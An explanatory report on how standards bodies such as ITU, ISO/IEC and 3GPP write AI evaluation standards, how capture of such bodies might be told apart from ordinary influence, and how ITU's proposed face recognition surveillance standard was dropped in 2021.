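# Technical standards bodies and the contest over AI safety evaluation standards

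## What do standards bodies do, and why does it matter who writes a test for AI?

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product, process or organisation, so that many people can apply the same ones repeatedly. Standards bodies write these documents under published rules. Their work covers such things as shipping containers, the symbols on car dashboards, Wi-Fi and bank cards (United States Studies Centre, *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, 2024). Several of these bodies are now writing standards for artificial intelligence, including evaluation standards, which set out how to test, measure or judge an AI system.

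Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. But governments cite standards in laws, buyers write them into contracts, and a manufacturer who departs from them may struggle to sell anything, so influence over the text can be valuable. The current worry about states bending standards to their own ends began with the debate over 5G mobile networks in the 2010s, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. It has since spread to AI, quantum technology and electric vehicles.

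### Who belongs, and who votes

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a treaty organisation whose full members are governments. It dates from 1865, when it dealt with the telegraph, and has been a United Nations agency since 1948. It has 193 member states, and more than 700 companies and other organisations pay to take part as sector members or associates, according to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024* (2024). Its standardisation arm, ITU-T, divides its work among study groups, which divide theirs into "Questions", each under a rapporteur. The finished standards are called Recommendations.

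Companies can argue their case in the study groups and hold leadership posts there, but only governments vote at the assembly that sets the work programme every four years. Most Recommendations pass by consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. They follow either a fast approval route or a slower one with formal consultation of governments. If a study group cannot agree, the assembly can adopt the text by a majority of member states.

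The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national bodies, one per country, such as Standards Australia or the Bureau of Indian Standards. Each body has one vote, whatever the country's size. Some are private associations, like the American National Standards Institute, and others are public agencies, like the Standardization Administration of China. A national body can join a committee as a P-member, which must vote, or as an O-member, which only observes. Each committee has a secretariat provided by one national body, and experts draft the standards in working groups, each led by a convenor. ISO and IEC share a joint committee for information technology, and the secretariat of its AI subcommittee, SC 42, has been in the United States since 2017.

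The participants in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which has specified every generation of mobile network since 3G, are mostly companies. Seven regional standards organisations run it as partners, and a company joins by affiliating with one of them, such as ATIS for North America. Member companies drive the work by bringing written proposals, called contributions, to meetings. In a column for PYMNTS (2024), three Qualcomm employees counted about 550 member companies in autumn 2023, holding 848 memberships because some firms hold several. Votes are equal per member, so a firm with several memberships has more votes than a firm with one. Similarly, a multinational can have staff in several countries' delegations to ISO.

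At the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), individual members vote on some standards and organisations vote on others. Its standards arm, IEEE SA, gives each organisation one vote, whatever its size.

### From proposal to publication

The first formal step at ISO is a proposal for a new work item, which the committee's national bodies vote on over three months. According to ISO, a majority must approve the proposal and several members must nominate experts to do the work. One AI project that recently passed this step is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a planned document on assessing systems that answer text prompts with text, which includes most chatbots. Voting closed on 10 June 2025, and a working group has since prepared a draft. The proposal's scope already named red teaming (a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail) among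 the methods, and the approved project repeats that scope word for word. This is normal, since members voted on the scope, but it gives whoever writes the proposal early influence over the method.

Next, a working group drafts the standard. Its members serve as independent experts rather than national delegates. An editor writes the text, and the group revises it until the members agree on a technical solution. The draft then goes to the parent committee, whose national bodies comment on it and ask for changes, sometimes over several rounds.

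The text reaches a wide public only after that. ISO circulates it to all its member bodies for three months, and each is supposed to gather comments in its own country before voting. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI, reached this stage in late 2022. The British national body took comments until 2 January 2023 from anyone who opened a free account on its website, according to the AI Standards Hub. The national bodies then have two months to vote yes or no on a final draft. ISO and IEC published 42001 on 18 December 2023.

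A test is easier to influence early in the process. At the final ballot, a national body can accept or reject the whole document, but it can no longer easily replace one measurement with another. The working group makes most of the choices about measurements. It is a much smaller group, and many members' employers pay for their time.

### Standards that connect, standards that manage, standards that test

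Most 3GPP specifications exist to make products work together. A phone that doesn't meet the specification cannot connect to the network, so market pressure enforces compliance. Etienne Chaponniere, a vice president of technical standards at Qualcomm, contrasted this with AI at a February 2026 panel in India, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). He said that telecoms companies cannot ship a product unless it complies, whereas AI safety standards typically come after the products, and companies comply once the standards are available.

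ISO/IEC 42001 is a different kind of standard, a management standard. It contains requirements for setting up, running and improving a system for managing AI, and applies to organisations of any size. Auditors check a company's policies, responsibilities and records rather than its models, so a company could pass the audit and still release a model that behaves badly.

Evaluation standards deal with the AI system itself. Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), for example, a tester starts from the risks of a given system and uses them to choose tests, such as checks on data quality or model performance. A chatbot that fails such a test still works as before, and its users may never notice, so an evaluation standard has force only when a law, a customer or a certifier requires systems to meet it.

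### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A voluntary standard becomes mandatory most directly when a government writes it into law. ITU Recommendations are voluntary internationally, but the Internet Society notes that member states can make them mandatory by adopting them into national laws or regulations. On the cover of the final draft of 42001, ISO and IEC warn reviewers that drafts may become standards to which national regulations refer. The European Union has a more formal device, the harmonised standard, which gives companies that follow it a presumption of compliance with an EU law.

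Trade law also pushes governments to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds WTO members, defines standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows an international standard and pursues an aim such as safety or national security, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they may try to prove otherwise.

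Article 5.4, the most important for testing, extends the same preference to conformity assessment, in which the maker or a third party checks that a product or organisation meets the requirements. A government that wants to test products by its own method when an international guide already exists must explain why if asked. The article allows many reasons, including national security, the prevention of deceptive practices and the protection of health or safety.

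So the preference is real but not absolute, and it has gaps. The agreement covers products but not services, so it applies more clearly to AI inside a medical device or a car than to a chatbot that a company offers only online. It does not list approved international bodies. It defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and a WTO committee later added six principles for how such bodies should work. Even with these limits, a test method that enters an international standard has an advantage in countries whose experts never saw the draft.

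Government purchasing also falls outside the agreement, under a separate treaty on procurement. A ministry that buys AI systems can make a standard a condition of its tenders without a vote in parliament. Private buyers do the same in contracts. Esther Tetruashvily, who leads OpenAI's work on standards, told the Digital Watch panel that standards help to translate a laboratory's risk practices into terms that customers along the supply chain can use. Certification makes this easier, because a buyer can ask for a certificate instead of examining the supplier. National adoption also helps. European standards organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and Slovenia published its national version in May 2026.

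Companies and governments follow ITU standards largely out of habit and convenience. ITU describes its Recommendations as non-binding but "generally complied with" because of their quality and because networks need them to interconnect. Of those two reasons, only quality applies to a safety test.

### What a test clause decides

The Chinese national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) shows how much can depend on the details. It sets safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction links it to the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. One clause requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks. To check this, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of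 at least 2,000 and counts the answers that meet the requirement.

Much of the test's strictness depends on the question bank rather than the pass mark. The reference method in the appendix requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. Whoever builds a bank of the minimum size, 2,000 questions, can distribute the other 870 freely and choose the wording and difficulty of all 2,000.

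Suppose a chatbot gives a risky answer to 4 percent of plain questions and to 30 percent of questions designed to trick it. If trick questions make up a fifth of the question bank, it will on average score 90.8 percent and pass. If they make up three tenths, the same chatbot will on average score 88.2 percent and fail.

The list of risks is also a choice. It starts with content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, and goes on to discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. Regulators elsewhere would keep some of these and drop others. A model could get round the 90 percent clause by refusing to answer, so the standard also tests refusals. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

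Some forty organisations drafted the standard, and its preface lists them. They include state institutes, universities and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Several of these companies offer services that the standard covers, so they helped write a test that their own products will face. This doesn't prove that anyone skewed the test in their own favour. Developers know how their systems behave, and a method written without them might be unworkable.

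The results of a Western industry benchmark similarly depend on its method. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on a five-step scale. Every grade except the top one is relative to a reference system, which MLCommons composes from the two best performers among small, openly available models. A chatbot earns "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as the reference. A chatbot with 16 violating answers per thousand would therefore rate "Fair" against a reference with 10, but "Good" against a reference with 12.

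### Who is writing AI tests now

At ISO and IEC, SC 42 is writing a series on AI testing. The overview was published in November 2025, and further parts cover verification, red teaming and generative systems. ITU has started working on tests for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. IEEE, ISO and IEC share an older series on software testing, which SC 42's overview adapts to AI. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards meant to support the EU AI Act. 3GPP is interested in AI mainly for its use in mobile networks.

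Governments and consortia outside these bodies are contributing methods to them. MLCommons has liaison status with SC 42, which gives it access to the committee's documents. Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI governance for the Singapore government, told the Digital Watch panel that she hoped to take testing methods through the ISO process within a year. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said the hurry was partly because regulators had referred to standards that did not yet exist, and a company that had invested little in standards work now needed them in order to comply.

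## What counts as capture of a standards body, and how can it be told from ordinary influence?

"Capture" comes from the study of government regulators, where it describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it is meant to control. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complained that observers apply the word to almost any regulatory failure, and they proposed a narrower definition. As quoted in Wallach's review of the book, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, it requires that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter and Moss admit in a footnote that probably no case meets all of this without controversy. Their nearest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, in the early 1970s.

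The economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture much more broadly, as any process through which special interests affect what the state does. His definition appears in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology regulation. Applied to standards bodies, it would make every one of them captured from the start, because special interests write the standards. Companies send engineers to meetings to promote their own technology, and everyone there knows it. Baron and Kanevskaia, in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, draw the line where the body itself, or someone who acts for it, such as a chair, takes sides. Participants may still fight hard for their own interests.

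Any definition of capture also needs an account of the public interest, or nobody can say that a decision departed from it. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be read from the statutes a legislature has passed. A standards body has no statute, but it has published aims and rules. ISO and IEC list fitness for purpose, compatibility and safety among the aims of standardisation, as the United States Studies Centre notes, and both require consensus.

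Strategic capture of a standard means that a state or a group of companies steers it to its own advantage, against what a balanced and informed process would have chosen. A process is balanced if the people the standard affects can take part on workable terms, and informed if they know the alternatives and what each would do. One standard is enough for capture in this sense, because a single biased test clause can do harm, but a claim that somebody has captured a whole body needs evidence of a pattern. Capture is also a matter of degree, as Moss and Carpenter conclude about regulators.

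Suppose a company whose chatbot fails mainly on trick questions proposes a safety test made up mostly of plain ones. If rivals, academics and regulators compare it with a harder test and accept it because the harder one gives unreliable results, the company has exercised ordinary influence. It would be capture if the group instead agreed to include trick questions and an editor employed by the company quietly left most of them out, even though the company would gain the same in both cases.

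### Seven routes and the traces they leave

One route to capture is filling the agenda. *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (Rühlig, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes how Chinese participants propose new work early because international standards are slow to change once they exist. Volume can matter too, and ITU-T participants have complained of dozens of weak proposals swamping their groups. Some of the volume comes from subsidies, which give people a reason to split one contribution into several. In 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan for a contribution to an international standard, and Rühlig cites payments of up to a million elsewhere. A flood of proposals is only a nuisance unless it displaces other work, so the evidence of capture would be a series of overlapping proposals from one source, together with minutes showing that the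 group postponed competing proposals or never reached them.

Chairing a group or editing its drafts gives more direct power. A chair decides whether the group has reached consensus or needs a vote, and can delay a discussion. In 3GPP the chair also words the question that members vote on. Baron and Kanevskaia report that participants have several times accused a chair of favouring a proposal from the chair's employer. Some of these complaints arose at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers take part as individuals, and the appeal bodies there found no conflict of interest. Evidence of a biased chair or editor would include rulings that repeatedly favour one side, objections in the minutes, and drafts that differ from what the meeting agreed.

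Rühlig reports a weaker sign of capture. In 2019 and 2020, half of the standards published by working groups with a Chinese secretariat came from Chinese recommendations, compared with about a quarter overall. But a country may well seek secretariats in fields where its industry is already strong, and its companies would propose more standards in those fields anyway.

Packing a vote means recruiting members to decide one ballot. Baron and Kanevskaia consider bodies with one vote per country especially vulnerable to this, since a country's vote may bear little relation to how much it contributes to a standard or uses it. The membership list would show newcomers who join shortly before the ballot, vote the same way and then stop participating. A rise in membership alone does not prove packing. The United States Studies Centre found that Iran has added 149 participating positions in ISO committees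 since 2017, but the Centre could not explain the increase.

A bloc vote relies on existing members. A government, or a parent company with several subsidiaries, tells its delegates how to vote, whatever they think of the proposal. Delegates may also vote alike because they share interests, so a vote against the voter's own commercial interest or earlier position is stronger evidence of a bloc. During the work on 5G, Lenovo switched its support from a coding method led by Qualcomm to one led by Huawei. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (ITIF, 2021) cites the switch as possible evidence of coordination. Proving that a company was instructed would require a directive or a witness, because a company can also change its vote under pressure from customers or public opinion.

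Patent owners have another reason to shape a standard, because anyone who implements it must license the patents it requires, known as standard-essential patents. Companies declare these patents to the standards body, so part of the evidence of their interest is public. A declared patent is evidence of capture only if the record also shows that the group had a comparable method available on better terms, and that the owner either kept that method out or hid the patent until the group had settled the text.

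Wealthy participants can also outlast poorer ones. ITIF, an American technology think tank, estimates that sending an engineer to standards meetings costs around $300,000 a year. A 3GPP member that misses three meetings in a row loses its vote, and regains it only at the second meeting it attends afterwards. Under the ITU's fast approval route, silence during the comment period counts as approval, so a member without the staff to read a draft in effect accepts it. Attendance lists would show which participants commented early but were absent when the group settled the text. If nobody intended this advantage, as is often the case, the result is bias rather than capture.

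Governments sometimes keep participants out on purpose. After the United States put Huawei on an export control list in 2019, 3GPP chairs briefly had to read out a statement of compliance with the American rules, and IEEE issued its own statement. Both organisations backed down after their members objected.

Forum choice leaves the clearest documentary evidence, because similar text turns up at different bodies. The Chinese proposal for a new internet protocol, "New IP", went first to the IETF, which rejected it, and then to the ITU, where it also failed. According to Rühlig, it later reappeared in a limited form at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. Western companies choose their forums too. Baron and Kanevskaia describe them as preferring industry-led bodies, while Chinese companies favour the ITU, whose standards some African and Asian governments adopt as regulation.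 Taking a proposal to a sympathetic body is legitimate, but it becomes suspect when that body lacks the expertise that the previous one used to reject the proposal.

Outsiders can rarely see most of these traces, so a true accusation of capture may be impossible for them to document. Congress instructed NIST, the American standards agency, to commission a study of China's role, and NIST hired Exovera, a research company owned by a US defence contractor. *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), the resulting study, found that neither ITU nor ISO publishes a record of the votes and discussions behind a standard. ISO does not name authors. ITU restricts its working documents to members and removes the names of editors and supporters from finished Recommendations.

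### What the usual counts measure

Because drafts and votes are hard to obtain, most of the debate relies on counts of contributions, leadership posts and declared patents. These mainly measure how active a participant is.

Chinese organisations submitted 54.4 percent of all contributions to ITU-T study groups in 2021, up from 28.8 percent in 2012, according to Rühlig. But a contribution can be a new proposal, a correction or a comment on somebody else's text, and the total includes rejected ones. The denominator also matters, since Chinese companies supported about 23 percent of all ITU-T work items but more than 65 percent of those that name supporters.

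Chinese officials also reward the numbers themselves. Exovera found official forms on which standards experts report how many chair positions they hold, votes they cast and meetings they attend. When people get money and credit for a count, that count is likely to rise even if their influence doesn't.

Leadership posts are better evidence, since chairs have real powers, but a country's share of posts depends on the level counted. In the study period that began in 2017, China held two of the 11 study group chairs in ITU-T, the same number as Japan and South Korea. Yet 56 of the 81 Questions within those groups had a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur. Exovera notes that researchers have yet to establish which level matters more. The difference between levels helps explain why two American studies a year apart disagreed. ITIF looked at membership and at the chairs and vice-chairs of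 the larger groups, and saw no outsized Chinese influence in ITU-T. Exovera also counted contributions, work items and posts at the level of Questions, and singled out ITU-T as the body where China dominates. A company's nationality can be uncertain too, since ITU counts Futurewei, a Huawei subsidiary, as American.

Companies themselves declare which of their patents are essential to a standard, and they have an interest in declaring many. Analysts have ranked Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia first in 5G patents, depending on the method.

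A low count doesn't rule out capture any more than a high count proves it, because a company with a single well-placed editor could change a test without appearing in any ranking. Adding a record of success doesn't help much either. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture of American transport rules from an industry's heavy involvement and consistent influence. Wallach objected that a business that wins its arguments legitimately would produce the same data.

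### A stricter test

Under a stricter test, capture has occurred only if the text differs from what a balanced process would have chosen and those who gained from the difference brought it about. Nobody can rerun a committee with different members, but there are partial substitutes. A reviewer can compare the published text with the alternatives the group rejected and the reasons it recorded. Specialists without a stake, or people who could not attend, can say what they would have changed. Sometimes another body has decided the same question differently. For AI evaluation standards, a reviewer can also check more directly by running the same systems through the adopted method and a rejected one to see whose results improve under the adopted method.

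An older American case shows how easily ordinary influence can be mistaken for capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to expand the broadcast spectrum, and later scholars called this capture by broadcasters who wanted less competition. According to Wallach, Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found that engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had also opposed expansion, and that the broadcasters were divided. Existing stations may have gained, but a balanced process could well have reached the same decision.

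Misconduct does not prove capture either. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, some officials at the agency that oversaw offshore drilling took bribes and gifts from the industry. But Christopher Carrigan, another contributor to the book, found broad public support for the agency's policy of putting energy production first, so the agency might have followed the same policy without the bribes.

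### Is Chinese participation a threat?

Those who see a coordinated Chinese campaign can point to published plans. In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a National Standardization Development Outline, which followed a research project called China Standards 2035. The plans gave international standards the same weight as domestic ones, named AI among the priorities, and promised to cite standards more often in regulation and public procurement. The state also helps companies coordinate. In 2013 it set up a group in which ministries, universities and companies prepared their positions on 5G before international meetings. ITIF reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in 2020 of coordinated votes and the use of diplomatic influence to win support.

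This is good evidence of intent and means, but not of outcomes. Carpenter and Moss describe a similar error in scholarship on American railway regulation. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have repeatedly quoted his letter as proof of capture, but it shows only that Olney expected capture. Chinese plans likewise show what officials want, but New IP failed, and Rühlig cautions that outsiders often overestimate China's unity.

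The ITU's work on smart cities is a stronger candidate for capture. Chinese editors led all its standards on performance indicators, which cities use to compare themselves. To establish capture, though, a critic would have to identify an indicator that a broader group would have rejected and explain who gained from it.

Other researchers think misuse is rare and most standards bodies are sound. According to Exovera, the vast majority of industry experts and other participants believed that ISO and IEC, though not ITU-T, had rules strong enough to stop any single actor from gaining outsized influence. The United States Studies Centre concluded in December 2024 that any capture of ISO or IEC was "yet to become apparent", and ITIF judged outcomes in 3GPP to be mostly fair.

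Much of this evidence consists of participation counts and the opinions of insiders, many of whom work for companies that have done well under the existing arrangements. They may notice a Chinese distortion sooner than one in their own favour. The lack of proven cases is also weaker evidence when the records are closed. Still, whoever alleges capture has to prove it, so this is the better-supported view for ISO and IEC as a whole.

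Chinese officials describe the same activity as a service to other countries. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 announcement by the State Administration for Market Regulation that China had led the development of 78 such standards, turning its experience into "global public goods". Of these, 29 are general standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. A country with wide experience of industrial AI may well have useful methods to share, but the total is another count of participation. It doesn't show who objected to these standards, what alternatives they displaced or how many people outside China use them, so it gives little support to either the officials' description or a critic's charge of domination.

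China's influence should also be judged against that of other countries. The United States Studies Centre found that China's secretariats and convenorships at ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, but members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, still held 84 percent of these posts. Countries outside the OECD other than China held 4.5 percent. Baron and Kanevskaia found that in 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE group behind Wi-Fi, Chinese participants' share of chairs was well below their share of attendance, although Huawei, like other large companies, had a larger share of chairs than of attendance. Rühlig considers the main Chinese practices similar to Western ones, except that the state does much of the funding and coordination that companies do for themselves elsewhere.

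Western governments have also become more openly strategic about standards. In 2022 the European Commission published a strategy that ties standards more closely to EU policy and law, with an "excellence hub" to guide work across member states. The EU also amended its standardisation rules in response to Chinese influence in ETSI, a change that American companies strongly criticised. In its 2023 strategy, the US government said that standards should reflect American values and help American industry compete, and a year later the White House planned incentives for taking part. ITIF had advised against going further and coordinating companies' positions, for fear that this would encourage the tactics Americans complain about. Promoting national values in this way is not capture, whether the government is American, European or Chinese.

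Long Western predominance does not prove capture either, since the companies that held the posts often had the most relevant expertise. But a committee in which Europeans and Americans held nearly all the posts was not balanced, so a standard is not captured merely because that committee would have written it differently.

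## What happened to the face recognition standard proposed at the ITU?

In September 2017 China Telecom, a state-owned operator, proposed that ITU-T write requirements for face recognition systems. ITU lists it among the papers for the October meeting of Study Group 16, which dealt with multimedia. The proposal led to a work item with a narrower title, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), coded F.FRAVSReqs. The group worked on the text for more than three years and dropped it in April 2021.

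The proposed standard mainly set out what a face recognition system should do, so it would not have been an evaluation standard. But governments fought over which approval route it should take, and ITU's tests for AI models go through the same routes. Outsiders cannot read the meeting papers, but ITU publishes their titles, dates and authors, which are enough to work out who did what, though some of the reasons remain guesswork.

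### Two years of drafting

According to ITU, China Telecom proposed four new clauses in June 2018 with the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The editors produced a new draft at a meeting in Ljubljana that July. ITU also lists a September 2019 paper in which China Telecom alone proposed three more clauses. The editors updated the draft again that October.

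The draft described uses of face recognition as well as technical requirements. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) gives examples, including finding suspects, checking identities in hotels and airports, recognising customers, and tracking people who often appear at certain points in a shopping mall. A system could compare two images, compare one image with a library, or compare every image in one library with every image in another. The last method suits mass searches, such as matching 1,000 wanted people against a million residents, which takes a billion comparisons.

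On 1 December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked drafts of this and other surveillance standards in *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*. According to the South China Morning Post's summary of that report, *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, systems would have to store facial features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, in a database. One suggested use was to find fugitives by comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library". The drafters expected to finish the draft by the end of 2019 and then send it for fast-track approval.

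### The fast route and the slow route

ITU introduced its fast route, the alternative approval process (AAP), in 2001. According to ITU's *Standards approval*, approving and publishing a standard took around four years on average until the mid-1990s, and AAP cut the average approval time to two months.

Under AAP, a study group or one of its working parties first agrees that a draft is mature, a step called consent. ITU then posts the draft online for a four-week "last call", when governments and companies can comment on equal terms. If nobody sends anything beyond editorial corrections, the text becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If there are substantive comments, experts revise the text and ITU posts it for another three weeks. If comments still arrive, the draft goes back to the study group. When time is short after the last call, the chair can send the draft and the unresolved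 comments straight to the next meeting.

The traditional approval process (TAP) begins when the study group "determines" that a draft is mature. ITU then consults governments for at least three months, and 70 percent of those that reply must authorise the group to consider approval. At the meeting that follows, the text passes only if no government present opposes it.

A single reply can decide the consultation. ITU Journal (2017), a Japanese periodical, reported that a smart-city text from Spain failed with 11 of 16 valid votes, or 68.75 percent. Japan had voted against it, although its comments were positive and it had explained its position to Spain beforehand. If Japan had abstained, the text would have won 11 of 15 votes, or 73 percent, and gone forward. After a discussion, the group accepted a new work item on the same subject.

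Resolution 40, adopted by ITU's standardisation assembly, guides the choice between the two routes. Texts with policy or regulatory implications belong under TAP, and the resolution lists subjects that suggest such implications, including tariffs, numbering, the secrecy of telecommunications and safety of life. The list does not name face recognition or surveillance, but it does include texts whose scope is in doubt. The members at a study group meeting choose the route, normally by consensus.

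In practice, AAP is the default. Study Group 16 sent 32 texts to AAP at its meeting in June and July 2020 and none to TAP. In April 2021 it sent 24 to AAP and one to TAP. A text that has policy implications can therefore pass quickly unless a member notices it and objects.

### How the work stopped

Study Group 16's experts on video surveillance, who worked under Question 12, met online on 18 December 2019, less than three weeks after the Financial Times report, and again from 31 March to 2 April 2020. ITU dates the switch of F.FRAVSReqs from AAP to TAP to March 2020, so it probably happened on 31 March, the first day of the second meeting. ITU names only the rapporteur as the source of the meeting's report, and the public record does not show who asked for the switch.

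In June, fourteen European states and the EU submitted a paper requesting the same change, according to ITU. They presumably wanted the study group to confirm what the smaller meeting had done, since ITU records the change as confirmed that month. Some of these governments may also have asked for the switch in March, but the June paper does not establish that. ITU also lists a joint paper from Canada and the United States, "Proposed way forward", and one from the United Kingdom. The experts debated what to do with the text but reached no consensus, according to ITU's summary of the meeting (2020). They invited more papers for the next meeting.

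Nineteen European states and the EU proposed stopping work on the standard in a paper that ITU dates to 6 April 2021. The study group met from 19 April and agreed to discontinue the work. The group's public summary (2021) omits the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone resisted it or whether China Telecom still wanted the standard.

The study group never determined that the draft was mature, so ITU never consulted governments on it, as the slow route requires. The switch to that route probably still weakened the proposal, because its supporters now knew that one government could block it at the end. But the study group ended the work by agreement, which could also have happened under AAP.

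It is also unclear whether the press report caused the switch. The timing fits, since the drafters had planned to seek fast approval around the end of 2019 and the change came within four months of the leak. But member governments could read the drafts without the leak, and some may have objected to the October version on their own. The report of the December meeting would be the best evidence, especially if it shows a government raising the question of the approval route for the first time.

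### Were the objections sound?

European critics thought the draft too broad and a threat to fundamental rights, Teleanu reports. Systems that detect race, age or skin colour could single out people in particular groups or lead to false accusations against them. The draft also did not clearly bar operators from selling biometric data or passing it on without consent. Critics argued that legislators, rather than a technical committee, should decide when face recognition is lawful. This was a good reason to use the Traditional Approval Process (TAP), because a text that recommends police uses plainly has policy implications.

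Two other objections were weaker. Some critics said it was too early to standardise face recognition, and that ISO and IEC were better places to do it. But ISO and IEC had already published a standard on biometrics in video surveillance in 2019, and their biometrics subcommittee had more than 100 standards, some of which could raise the same privacy and discrimination problems. Critics also suspected that the proposers had chosen a multimedia group, Study Group 16, to avoid attention. Participants told Teleanu that the choice was natural because the group had worked on video surveillance for many years.

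The lack of relevant experts was a more serious problem. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* quotes Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, as saying that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". If she is right, the process was not informed enough to guard against capture, because almost nobody present had the job of explaining how the standard would affect the people under surveillance. TAP brings in more governments but not these experts.

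*China's move on face-recognition standards* (Axios, 2019) doubted that a technical body was an effective place to settle humanitarian questions, but noted that rights groups had few other places to challenge China's treatment of the Uighurs. It also expected China to present an ITU standard as a UN endorsement of its own use of face recognition.

The countries most likely to adopt the standard also took no part in the dispute, at least on paper. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, told the Financial Times that African states tend to go along with what China and the ITU propose because they lack the resources to develop their own standards. No African or Latin American government signed any of the papers for or against the switch, and the European states, which may have protected people in those countries, did not represent them.

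In *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, Wouters accepts that Western governments officially acted to protect privacy and personal data, but adds that corporate influence, consistency with existing standards and the preservation of Western dominance over norms were also at stake.

### Was it an attempt at capture?

Chinese companies sold surveillance equipment in many countries, and a standard that described their systems would have helped them sell more. Chinese organisations wrote the known proposals for new clauses, and in 2020 a Huawei employee chaired Study Group 16, according to ITU (2020). But there is no public evidence that the chair favoured the text, and the group dropped it while Chinese organisations were still leading most of its surveillance work. The organisations filed their proposals under their own names and followed the normal procedure.

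This looks like ordinary promotion of a self-serving draft that failed when more governments became involved. Showing attempted capture would require evidence that its authors tried to keep out objections or alternatives, for example by misreporting what a meeting had agreed. The wider group's refusal to accept the draft suggests only that the earlier, narrower process was unbalanced.

ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) argued that no other country can match China's ability to coordinate its companies and pressure foreign governments, especially at the ITU. In this dispute, though, the coordination outsiders can document is European. Teleanu points out that American participants once accused the EU of bloc voting in standards bodies, much as they now accuse China. Openly signing a joint paper does not amount to capturing a standards body, whether the signatories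 are nineteen states or four Chinese organisations.

A source who worked closely with the ITU told the Financial Times that proposed standards for smart street lights closely matched the design of ZTE's product, Smart Street 2.0. Even if the resemblance is real, a claim that ZTE had captured the group would depend on whether the group had considered rival designs.

### The surveillance standards that passed

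The switch to TAP applied to one work item and not to related ones. Teleanu counted 33 items on surveillance in ITU-T between 2017 and 2020, nearly all of them in Study Group 16. Editors from Chinese companies, universities and other organisations led them. By November 2021, ITU had approved 15, dropped two and was still working on the other 16.

Some of the approved texts cover face recognition. In ITU's *F.743.7* (2019), on big data in visual surveillance, Teleanu describes a scenario in which users search large amounts of video for a person by facial features, clothing colour or build. *F.743.7* received consent on 29 March 2019 and approval on 14 May, 46 days later and more than six months before the leak. Another 2019 Recommendation lists face identification as an optional function of a surveillance system.

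The dispute did not slow the rest of the work much. At the 2020 meeting that reached no agreement on F.FRAVSReqs, the same experts finished three other surveillance texts and started five more. In April 2021 they sent another three to AAP, including a test specification for surveillance networks. A related project on vehicle recognition, ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018), had the same two editors as the face recognition text and was still under AAP in 2024. In 2023 ITU approved security requirements for video surveillance through AAP, although it notes that the group had agreed to delay the last call by six weeks.

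There are reasons to treat these texts differently. Security requirements may protect the people being filmed, and mentioning a function as optional recommends it less strongly than devoting a whole standard to it. But the search scenario in F.743.7 resembles the uses that critics attacked in F.FRAVSReqs. A title containing "face recognition" probably attracted more attention than a clause in a document about big data, and texts that attract no attention are easier to approve under AAP.

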